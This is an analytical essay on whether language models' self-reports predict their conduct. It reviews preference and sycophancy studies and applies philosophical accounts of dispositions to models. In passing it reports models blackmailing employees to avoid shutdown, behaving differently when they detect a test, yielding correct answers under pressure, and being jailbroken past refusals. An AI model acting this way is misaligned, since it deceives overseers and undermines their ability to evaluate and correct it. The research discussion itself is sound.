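One possible reason is that a general statement doesn't determine what to do in a particular case. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 25 models by matching each statement to scenarios that tested it.

Researchers took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from psychological questionnaires and rewrote them to be about giving advice. For example, a statement about putting yourself in the shoes of someone who has upset you became a recommendation that people do so. A model then generated scenarios in which a user asks for advice and has two options, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. After three people checked each scenario, 2,262 remained, covering 155 statements. Ten other people chose the option they thought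 was better.

The tested models rated how much they agreed with each statement. Separately, they gave advice on each scenario 20 times in their own words, and a judge model recorded which option they recommended.

All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait, and they didn't reliably predict differences within a single model. For several traits, models tended to act less in line with the statements they agreed with more strongly.

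The impulsiveness result is less contradictory than it sounds. Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that an obvious right answer couldn't explain a model's choice. Someone who generally thinks before acting could reasonably take the quick option in more than half of these scenarios. The ratings' failure to rank the models correctly is better evidence of a mismatch, because it doesn't depend on treating the middle of the rating scale as equivalent to a 50% rate.

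The models also had to recommend one option in at most two sentences. Without that instruction, most of them often said both options were possible. The study therefore compares self-ratings with the advice a model gives when a user insists on a clear answer, which may differ from its usual advice. It doesn't test what the model itself would do with tools.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared general principles with choices in described cases. They wrote 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and several concrete cases for each question. Their simplest measure is

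$$D = \left|P(\text{principle} \mid \text{cases}) - P(\text{principle})\right|$$

where $P(\text{principle})$ is how often the model endorses a principle in general and $P(\text{principle} \mid \text{cases})$ is how often its choices in the cases fit it. The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A difference of 0.37 could mean, for instance, that a model endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it 53% of the time. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on most of the general questions, although it did choose in the concrete cases.

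Not all of these differences are inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 answered that sacrificing one life to save five was morally acceptable. It chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation, but the general question was only about sacrificing one life. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. A model can answer yes about people in general and then, when playing a particular character, choose the richer partner without contradicting itself.

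In the dating cases, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when it played a man and the richer one when it played a woman with the same looks and income. It explained the woman's choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender, the only thing that had changed. A model can therefore give a reasonable-sounding principle for a choice that depended on something else.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

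Gu and colleagues call the choices in their cases revealed preferences, but the models are not actually steering a car. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that such choices are still hypothetical. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen.

In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When the tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. In another experiment, they chose which of two questions to answer, and in a third they chose between pieces of professional work.

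Wang and colleagues turned the choices between questions and between jobs into Elo scores, which chess players also use. If options $i$ and $j$ have scores $E_i$ and $E_j$, the probability that the model picks $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_i - E_j)/400}}$$

A gap of 600 points means the model picks the higher option about 97% of the time. The models strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. These questions scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones, so a model choosing between the two would pick the unwelcome one only about 14% of the time. The models labelled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

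This matters for the pushback question because a model that would keep its answer in a dispute might still prefer to avoid the dispute. A test that only records whether the model keeps its answer wouldn't detect that preference.

Making a model do the task it chooses doesn't by itself turn a stated preference into a revealed one, because the model names its choice in the first line of its reply, before doing any work. The work can affect the choice only because the model reads in the prompt that it will have to do it. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens, on the grounds that the model didn't know this would happen. By the same reasoning, a model that expected to do the task but never started would make the same choices. The design is useful because the prompt presents a real choice, as a user's request would.

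The experiments have no condition where a model only says which task it would choose, without then doing it, so they can't show whether stated preferences match these choices. But they do show a match between what models write freely and which tasks they choose. Wang and colleagues let the models write whatever they liked, then created questions that would elicit similar writing and mixed them with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the questions based on free writing to every other type, often by hundreds of points. Part of this preference may be for the wording, since the models also preferred well-written questions and a language model wrote these.

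Giving the models tools changed what they did with their freedom. When they could only write, their essays were much alike, and a judge model labelled 84% of them contemplative. With a command line and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualizations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's point about outputs, because someone who had read only the essays would have expected the models to spend their time in similar ways.

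### What carries over

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain that the safety concern about models acting against human interests assumes that models have consistent preferences and that these preferences influence what they do. A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked but otherwise behave as if it had no ranking.

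One way to test whether a model's answers predict its conduct is to offer it something it says it prefers as a reward for doing well. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a competition of this kind, in which the models first ranked outcomes coherently and mostly sensibly, for example preferring to save more lives. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) also tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance. Wang and colleagues report that the study found no reliable effect, but Zhou and Ackerman caution that preferences might still drive behaviour in environments they didn't test.

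A model's choices seem to predict its other choices better than its answers to questions do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences models express when asked dedicated questions with their choices in three games where a player's own payoff conflicts with other goals. Without a persona, the models' answers suggested more concern for others and the environment than their play did. Choices in one game predicted choices in another better than the answers did, and generally at least as accurately as the priorities assigned to the model through a persona.

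A model's answers and play can differ even if its preferences are the same in both settings. It might prefer a fair outcome but misjudge which move leads to one. Similarly, a choice depends on the probabilities the model assigns as well as on its preferences, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask for the model's probabilities along with its choice and then infer the preferences that best explain its choices.

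For example, suppose a model thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a disease and recommends treatment. If it minimizes expected cost, then

$$0.1 \times \text{cost of missing the disease} \geq 0.9 \times \text{cost of needless treatment}$$

so it must regard missing the disease as at least nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If the model says that the two mistakes are equally bad, its statement doesn't match its choice. Wang and colleagues report that Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in models' choices. Where the choices imply a different ratio each time, no single statement could match them all.

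The studies suggest that an answer predicts conduct best when the two are similar in content and form. The link is stronger between choosing among questions and writing freely on the same topics, or between one game and another. It is weaker when a broad statement is used to predict a particular recommendation, a ranking to predict effort, or chat to predict tool use. Similar content isn't always enough. Kocielnik and colleagues asked about sycophancy in a specific task, and the link still disappeared in a new session. No study here changes one kind of similarity at a time, so it isn't clear which kind matters most.

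People's answers to moral questions also differ from their conduct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) found a larger gap when people were told less about the context of a hypothetical problem, which suggests that a fuller description might bring models' answers closer to their conduct too. Bostyn and colleagues (2018) found that answers to dilemmas like the trolley problem didn't predict decisions in a real dilemma. Expertise doesn't seem to close the gap. In the studies that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young review, professional ethicists voted and answered students' emails about as often as other academics, and returned library books less often. These findings are a reason to check whether a questionnaire predicts models' conduct, but they don't show that models have the same gap for the same reasons.

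### When a model takes the situation for a test

Even a realistic scenario can give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose a model gives way in 5% of the exchanges it classifies as tests and 30% of those it classifies as real conversations. Its overall rate of giving way then depends on the share of exchanges it classifies as tests.

| Setting | Share of exchanges it treats as tests | Rate of giving way |
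|---|---|---|
| Researchers' test | 80% | 10% |
| Ordinary use | 10% | 27.5% |

If this model predicts that it will give way 10% of the time, the prediction will match the researchers' test results, but users will see a rate almost three times as high. Conversely, a model might correctly predict its conduct in ordinary use but appear to be wrong because it behaved unusually well in the test.

There is evidence that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behavior in real tests. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, agents built on models from all the leading developers sometimes blackmailed company employees to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list this study among several in which models behaved differently when they were aware of an evaluation.

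Researchers can look for this effect by sorting runs according to whether the model wrote that the situation was real. A difference between the two groups doesn't prove that the belief caused the conduct. Whatever leads a model to do harm might also lead it to describe the situation as real, or a detail that appeared in only some runs might have affected both. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. A better method is to change the belief and keep everything else the same. Hua and colleagues (2026) took a step towards this by altering the internal states of models that recognise tests, so that the models would act as they would in deployment.

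Wang and colleagues think that awareness of a test is less of a problem for their results, because the model has to do whichever task it picks and it is rarely obvious which choice would look good. The second reason is better, since a model has little apparent reason to fake a dislike of alphabetical sorting. That reason doesn't apply to the pushback question, where a good assistant is obviously supposed to keep a correct answer.

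### Checking whether a questionnaire works

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that good safety assessments have to put agents in realistic situations. They would still welcome a questionnaire shown to be valid, and they suggest testing one by training models to have a known tendency and checking whether the questionnaire detects it across different scaffolds and situations.

Researchers could train one model to abandon correct answers in half of all disputes and another to abandon them almost never, then ask both whether they would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back. If both answer no, the question can't detect even a large difference in conduct.

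Betley and colleagues' risk-seeking models pass a simple version of this test, but models may report a deliberately trained tendency more easily than an unintended one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young therefore recommend also using models whose ordinary behaviour is already known. Blandfort and Pawar's twelve entries could be used this way for pushback.

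## What counts as a disposition, and whether language models have any

In the everyday sense, a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A model trained to abandon correct answers in half of all disputes has one even while nobody is arguing with it, just as a glass on a shelf is fragile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), philosophers find such properties puzzling because fragility seems as real as size or shape, yet two glasses can differ in fragility even if neither ever breaks. The puzzle matters for hypothetical questions because a disposition seems like the natural thing to make a model's claim "I would keep my answer" true. If language models have no dispositions, it is unclear what else could make it true.

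### The simple analysis and its counterexamples

Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all explained dispositions with "would" statements. On this simple analysis, a thing is disposed to do A when S happens if and only if it would do A if S happened. For example, a glass is disposed to break when something hits it if and only if it would break if something hit it.

In a counterexample published in 1994, C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, which senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but until then it has no disposition to conduct. A device that works in reverse would make a live wire go dead at the moment of contact, so that wire has the disposition but would never show it. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if its trigger would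 remove it, and they call whatever removes it a fink.

Masks and mimics cause similar trouble. A glass in thick packing is still fragile, but it wouldn't break if something hit it, because the packing masks its fragility. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but suppose a man nearby hates styrofoam and would tear up the dish if he heard something hit it. The dish would end up broken if something hit it, so it mimics fragility.

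In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis accepts Martin's refutation and repairs the analysis. He imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a glass and would make it unbreakable the moment anything hit it. The glass has the same internal structure as other, fragile glasses from the same production line, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too. On his view, a thing's dispositions depend on what it is like in itself and on the laws of nature, not on its surroundings. A thing is disposed to do A when S happens if it has an internal property, called a causal basis, that together with S would cause it to do A if S happened and the thing kept the property for long enough. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because it would break if it kept its structure when something hit it.

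This deals with finks but not with masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break when struck. Lewis's answer is to describe the disposition more fully. Just as a poison is something that kills people who swallow it without its antidote, the glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing. Choi and Gundersen use this method for all the counterexamples and so keep the simple analysis. They hold that the packed glass has no disposition to break when struck. The drawback is that two glasses with the same structure can have different dispositions because of what surrounds them, and Lewis's answer about packing seems to have the same drawback. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that Choi's and Gundersen's defenses fail for similar reasons.

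### Finks, masks and mimics in language models

In Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy task, a questionnaire made several models much less likely to switch their answers. A question that changes later behaviour in this way resembles a fink only loosely, because Martin's device reacts to the trigger, which here is the pushback, and ordinary users don't hand out a questionnaire before they disagree. A test program that always asks "Would you abandon it?" just before it pushes back is closer to Martin's device, because it too acts when the trigger is on its way. Inside that program, "If a user pushed back, the model would keep its answer" can be true even if the model switches its answer everywhere else.

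Even then, the question may not remove the tendency to give way, because the weights are the same before and after. If the disposition belongs to the weights, the tendency remains and the earlier exchange only stops it from showing, which makes the question a mask. But if the disposition belongs to the conversation, which the question has changed, the tendency may be gone.

A service that switches between models is a clearer example of a fink. Suppose it normally runs a model that gives way under pressure, but a program switches to a firmer model when it detects a dispute. Pushing back then removes the service's tendency to give way. The program could act after the reply has begun, as long as it does so before the model concedes. Lewis makes the same point about circuit breakers, which cut the current after contact but before it can kill anyone. Users of the service will never see it give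 way, though the original model still does when run without the switching program.

A system prompt that suppresses a tendency is a good example of a mask. Suppose a model gives up correct answers when users object, but stops doing so when an operator adds "Keep a correct answer unless the user gives you a reason to change it". If the operator removes the line, the model gives way again, just as a glass breaks when struck without its packing. It is hard to decide which condition counts as unmasked, because a model always has some context. Even an empty system prompt is a context, and users of a company's assistant may never encounter it. One could equally call the model firm and say that the empty prompt masks its firmness.

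Philosophers often try to avoid this problem by defining fragility as a disposition to break under standard conditions. Critics reply that if "standard" only means that nothing prevents the breaking, the definition just says that a fragile glass would break unless it didn't. A developer makes the same mistake by claiming that a model sticks to its correct answers under normal conditions, then treating every failure as a sign that conditions weren't normal. The claim can be tested only if the developer lists the conditions beforehand.

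Training can also suppress a tendency, in which case whatever suppresses it is part of the weights. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests unless the user adds a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around its training. We could say that the model is disposed to comply with harmful requests but its training prevents it, or that it has no disposition to comply with them unless they include a jailbreak. Choi argues that an object isn't fragile if its own structure would protect it from breaking. Other philosophers disagree, and Lewis allows one thing to have opposite dispositions at once, each with its own causal basis. A safety assessor can avoid the dispute by reporting that the model refuses the request without the jailbreak and complies when the jailbreak is added.

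Lewis also describes a glass that has only one of the two properties it needs in order to break, but would gain the other if something hit it. He doesn't count this glass as fragile before it is hit, because the property it already has would be only part of what makes it break. Some language models resemble this glass. *Where is the Mind?* reviews experiments in which training on insecure code led models to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. It argues that the weights must already have contained the means of producing these answers, because such narrow training could not have created them all. Some carefully written conversations have the same effect without any training. A conversation with the ordinary assistant therefore already has part of what malicious answers require, and the right text would supply the rest. On Lewis's analysis, that conversation shouldn't be called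 malicious before the text is added, though a developer would still want to know how little text is enough to produce malicious answers.

Role-play instructions can make a model mimic a disposition it may not have. Suppose a user tells the model to play a timid clerk who agrees with every customer, and the user then disputes a correct answer. The model abandons the answer, but perhaps only because it is following the instruction. A tester can check by asking it to play a stubborn clerk instead. If it now defends every answer, right or wrong, the instruction explains its behavior in both cases, and neither case shows how it responds to pressure without such an instruction.

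Whether this kind of giving way matters depends on the disposition we are interested in. Lewis points out that a fragile thing has to break in the usual direct way, which is why it sounds wrong to call the styrofoam dish fragile. But a virus can be lethal without killing directly, as HIV is when it weakens the body's defences and other infections do the killing. "Sycophantic" is like "fragile" in this respect, because it suggests that the model gives way to please the user. But a model that gives way in character can still leave a hospital with a wrong answer, and the hospital has little reason to care how that answer came about.

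### How many cases are enough

*On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), by Manley and Wasserman, raises five further problems for analyses based on a "would" statement. One concerns Achilles' heels. Suppose a model keeps its answers against every kind of pushback except one odd phrase. We wouldn't normally call it disposed to give way, but if the next user is about to type that phrase, the closest situation with pushback is one where the model gives way, so the simple analysis wrongly counts it as disposed to do so. Another problem is that one model can be more disposed to give way than another, but "it would give way" has no degrees.

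Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to do A when S happens if it would do A in a suitable proportion of the cases where S happens. Each case is a scenario that specifies everything that could affect the response. The suitable proportion depends partly on the trigger and partly on the conversation in which someone describes the disposition. The packed glass still counts as fragile because it would break in enough of the cases where something hits it, most of which involve no packing. The model with the Achilles' heel doesn't count as disposed to give way, because the one phrase that makes it do so appears in a tiny share of the cases where someone pushes back.

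For a language model, this amounts to adding a threshold $\theta$ to the weighted rate from earlier:

$$R(A \mid S, D) \ge \theta$$

Suppose a model gives way in 12.5% of disputes. A school that wants a tutor might say it has a disposition to give way, while a developer whose last model gave way in 60% of disputes might call it firm. They can agree on the rate and disagree only about how high it must be to count as a disposition.

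Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that Manley and Wasserman's cases have to be maximally specific. For a language model, a case would then include the result of the random draw, so in each case the model would either give way or not. This doesn't change the overall figure if we weight each possible draw by its probability, because the share of cases where the model gives way then equals its average chance of giving way.

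Counting the cases is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are infinitely many ways to hit a glass, so it isn't clear what a proportion of them would be, and that some should count for more than others. For a language model, the number of cases is finite, because a context has a maximum length and is made up of tokens from a fixed list. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. But the cases still need weights, because nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and nobody who asks about pushback wants to know how the model responds to gibberish.

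If a tester weights contexts by actual use, a model could lose a disposition without any change to its parameters. For example, if most operators added the line about keeping correct answers to their system prompts, the model would give way in fewer conversations and might fall below the threshold. This conflicts with Lewis's principle that things with the same internal structure have the same dispositions. A tester who wants to keep the principle can use a fixed set of contexts, with fixed weights, for every model.

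Because of chance, a thing can also have a disposition when the matching "would" statement is false. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek gives that name to dispositions that a thing might not display when the trigger comes, and he describes such cases as entirely familiar. For example, a model that keeps its correct answers 95% of the time is disposed to keep them, but on Hájek's view it is false that it would keep the next one, because it might not.

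### Character in people and models

Philosophers and psychologists have a similar dispute about human character. In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris defends situationism, the view that situations often explain conduct better than broad traits such as compassion do. In a well-known experiment behind this view, John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) had seminary students walk past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. Doris accepts that people have stable tendencies but thinks they are narrow, such as courage in one kind of danger.

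The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda (1995) drew a more positive conclusion from the way people vary. In the observations they used, of children at a summer camp, one child might be aggressive when an adult gave a warning but not when another child teased him, while a second child did the opposite, and these patterns tended to recur. Mischel and Shoda regard a stable pattern of if-then responses as part of someone's personality, so two children can be equally aggressive on average and still have different personalities.

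Most philosophers of dispositions similarly accept multi-track dispositions, which link different triggers to different responses. An electron's charge, for example, disposes it to experience a different force at each distance from another charge, and this variation doesn't make the charge unstable.

Huang and Zhang's results suggest that models can have if-then patterns too. GPT-5-mini switched its moral verdicts mostly in response to an opposing opinion, while Claude Haiku 4.5 switched more in response to a mild challenge. If each pattern recurs with new questions and wordings, it is a stable fact about that model, even though responses to the two kinds of pushback are only weakly correlated.

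Mischel and Shoda's idea needs a restriction, though. A model's weights give it some probability of abandoning a correct answer in every context. If each "if" can be a complete text, then every model has a stable pattern, even one whose answer flips whenever someone adds a comma. A pattern should only count as a trait if it is simple enough that a short list of situation types predicts what the model does in new contexts. A stable pattern may also not be the trait people hoped for. For example, few people would call a model reliable if it predictably keeps correct answers only when it classifies the conversation as a test.

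### What has the disposition

An example from Lewis helps identify what has a disposition. Willie is a weak pacifist with a very large brother who is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who picks on Willie will suffer for it, but Lewis attributes the disposition behind this to the brother, because its causal basis is in him. When a model gives in to pushback, we can likewise ask where to find the property that combines with the pushback to cause the reply.

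The weights are an obvious candidate, since they influence every reply and persist between conversations. But Chalmers denies that we talk to the model itself. *Where is the Mind?* reports his objections that a model is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently across contexts for any coherent description of its character. These are good reasons not to treat the weights as a single person with one set of beliefs and desires, but weaker reasons to deny that the weights, as they run on actual computers, have dispositions. The same weights can be disposed to produce timid replies after one prompt and stubborn replies after another, just as the force on an electron varies with its distance from another charge.

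Chalmers favours the conversation instead, and calls what we talk to a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to describe behaviour that makes sense in terms of beliefs and desires without claiming that the system really has them. Jonathan Birch objects that the steps of a conversation share only the transcript and the weights, which is too little to make them a lasting individual.

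*Where is the Mind?* replies that the model also stores internal results for each token and uses them to generate later ones. It reports an experiment on a conversation that had gradually led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When only the stored results for its own earlier replies were altered, with the transcript unchanged, it called itself a language model all ten times. A property of the running conversation was therefore part of the causal basis of its answer. Without such changes, though, the weights and the transcript determine the stored results almost exactly, so a tester can recreate them by copying the text into a new session with the same model.

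The disposition could also belong to the persona the model plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) recommends describing models in terms of role play because this lets people use words like "knows" and "thinks" without ascribing human characteristics that models lack. We can then call the assistant persona firm, as we call Hamlet hesitant. This is a sensible way to talk, but Hamlet's hesitation doesn't cause anything outside the play. If the persona's firmness is supposed to explain the model's outputs, something in the system has to correspond to it.

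*Where is the Mind?* looks for this in the model's activations. It treats a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that can recur across conversations. It cites Gilg and colleagues, who found an internal signal for how much a model favours a task. In the default assistant, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for phishing emails, but in an "evil" persona it is strong for phishing. Personas also seem to affect a model more deeply than ordinary roles do. Berczi and Kim found that an assistant playing Voldemort refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not. The second model seems to have acquired some of the villain's dispositions, while the first mimics them. The evidence that personas have natural boundaries is only partial.

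Goldstein and Lederman hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. They attribute to each running instance of ChatGPT desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus any goals that its prompt provides. This description is simple and often predicts behaviour correctly. But when a user insists on a wrong answer, a desire to be honest would lead the model to keep the correct one, and a desire to be helpful might seem to lead it to agree, so the prediction depends on which desire is stronger. *Where is the Mind?* adds that models can take on other personas without being instructed to, and that Goldstein and Lederman's description predicts these cases poorly.

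*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that weights can encode stable psychological profiles, which are only potential minds until a conversation brings them out. Even if such a profile isn't yet a mind, the weights can already be disposed to produce the character it describes, because a disposition can exist without showing itself. The paper also allows a character to continue when a different model takes over the conversation.

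The choice between these candidates changes how we describe the examples from earlier. Suppose a model tends to give way in new sessions.

| What has the disposition | A system prompt or earlier question makes it hold firm | The user tells it to play a timid clerk |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The text masks their tendency to give way | This is one more context in which they produce timid replies |
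| The conversation | It has no tendency to give way while the text is there | It gains a tendency to give way |
| The persona | The text masks the tendency, unless it changes the persona | The role mimics timidity, unless it changes the persona |

People who disagree about these descriptions can still agree about what the model will do in any context. The disagreement matters more when someone makes a general claim. If a developer says its model isn't disposed to give way, a customer should ask whether this is still true without the developer's system prompt.

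### An argument against every "I would"

Someone who has read about models that change their answers after a questionnaire, a story or a new persona might conclude that none of their "would" answers are true. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A model's "would" answer is true only if something about the system settles what it would do.
2. Only a stable disposition could settle this.
3. Language models lack stable dispositions.
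4. So their "would" answers are not true.

Something must determine what a model would do, but it need not be part of the model. A packed glass would survive a blow because of its packing, and a bully who picked on Willie would come to grief because of Willie's brother. Similarly, "I would keep my answer" can be true because of an operator's system prompt. We can accept the requirement if "the system" includes everything that affects the reply.

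An answer to a hypothetical question can be true or false even when no stable disposition makes it so. Martin's dead wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, although it has no disposition to do so. For a language model, a complete context fixes the probability of each reply, however differently the model behaves in other contexts, so an answer like "about 5%" is true or false for that context. A probability close to 0 or 1 also comes close to settling a yes-or-no answer.

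A defender of the argument can correctly reply that hypothetical questions are rarely about one complete context. "If a user pushed back" covers many exchanges, and the probability of a response in one of them doesn't determine what happens in the rest. The answer therefore does require some stability, but the model only has to behave alike across the exchanges that the question covers. A question about a bare "are you sure?" in a new session requires much less stability than a question about every kind of pushback.

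Language models do have some stable dispositions in this limited sense. The blog post *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025) reports asking four models for their favourite animal ten times each, always in a new chat. ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 said "octopus" every time, and the four models together said it in 37 of 40 chats. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be remarkable with so many animals to choose from. The post also argues that models misdescribe how they would answer if the questions came in a different order, so a model can have a stable tendency without accurately describing how it depends on context.

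Other behaviours, such as switching moral verdicts in the sycophancy task, are less stable. The argument may therefore work for a broad question about sycophancy but fail for a narrow one about favourite animals, so it cannot show that all "would" answers are untrue.

Suppose a model abandons its answer under pressure half the time in every context. As with the unflipped coin, "I would keep it" and "I would abandon it" are then both false for David Lewis, but neither true nor false for Stalnaker. Either prediction would fail to be true on both views, but it doesn't follow that the model would do the opposite. If a model keeps its answer 95% of the time, then on Stalnaker's view we can be 95% confident that it would keep the next one, which is often all a user needs.

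### Truth within a stated domain

On accounts that make the meaning of "would" depend on the conversation, such a system's answers can still be true, provided that speakers specify the domain of possibilities. A model in the sycophancy task might always switch its answer in new sessions but never after questions about judging independently. "I would switch" is then true if the domain contains only new sessions without a questionnaire, and "I would keep my answer" is true if it contains only sessions that begin with those questions. The model's weights are the same in both cases, and neither statement requires it to behave the same way in both domains.

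On von Fintel's account, "I would keep my answer" is false if the model gives way in even one situation in the domain, and over many exchanges random sampling will usually produce one. Speakers could treat such cases as irrelevant, as Karen Lewis does with the chance of the air leaving an office. That is reasonable for a chance of one in a billion, but a 5% chance of giving way is hard to dismiss when the question is about giving way. Stating how often the model gives way across the domain is then more informative than answering yes or no.

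It is also easy to make a "would" statement true by shrinking the domain until only favourable cases remain. For example, almost any model would keep its answer if the domain included only users who object once, politely, and then apologise. To prevent this, the people asking should fix the domain before they see any results. A school that wants a tutor for argumentative students needs a domain that includes the objections its students make. If the model keeps its correct answers in only 60% of these disputes, the school shouldn't accept "I would keep my answer" as true, even if the model always keeps its correct answers with other users.
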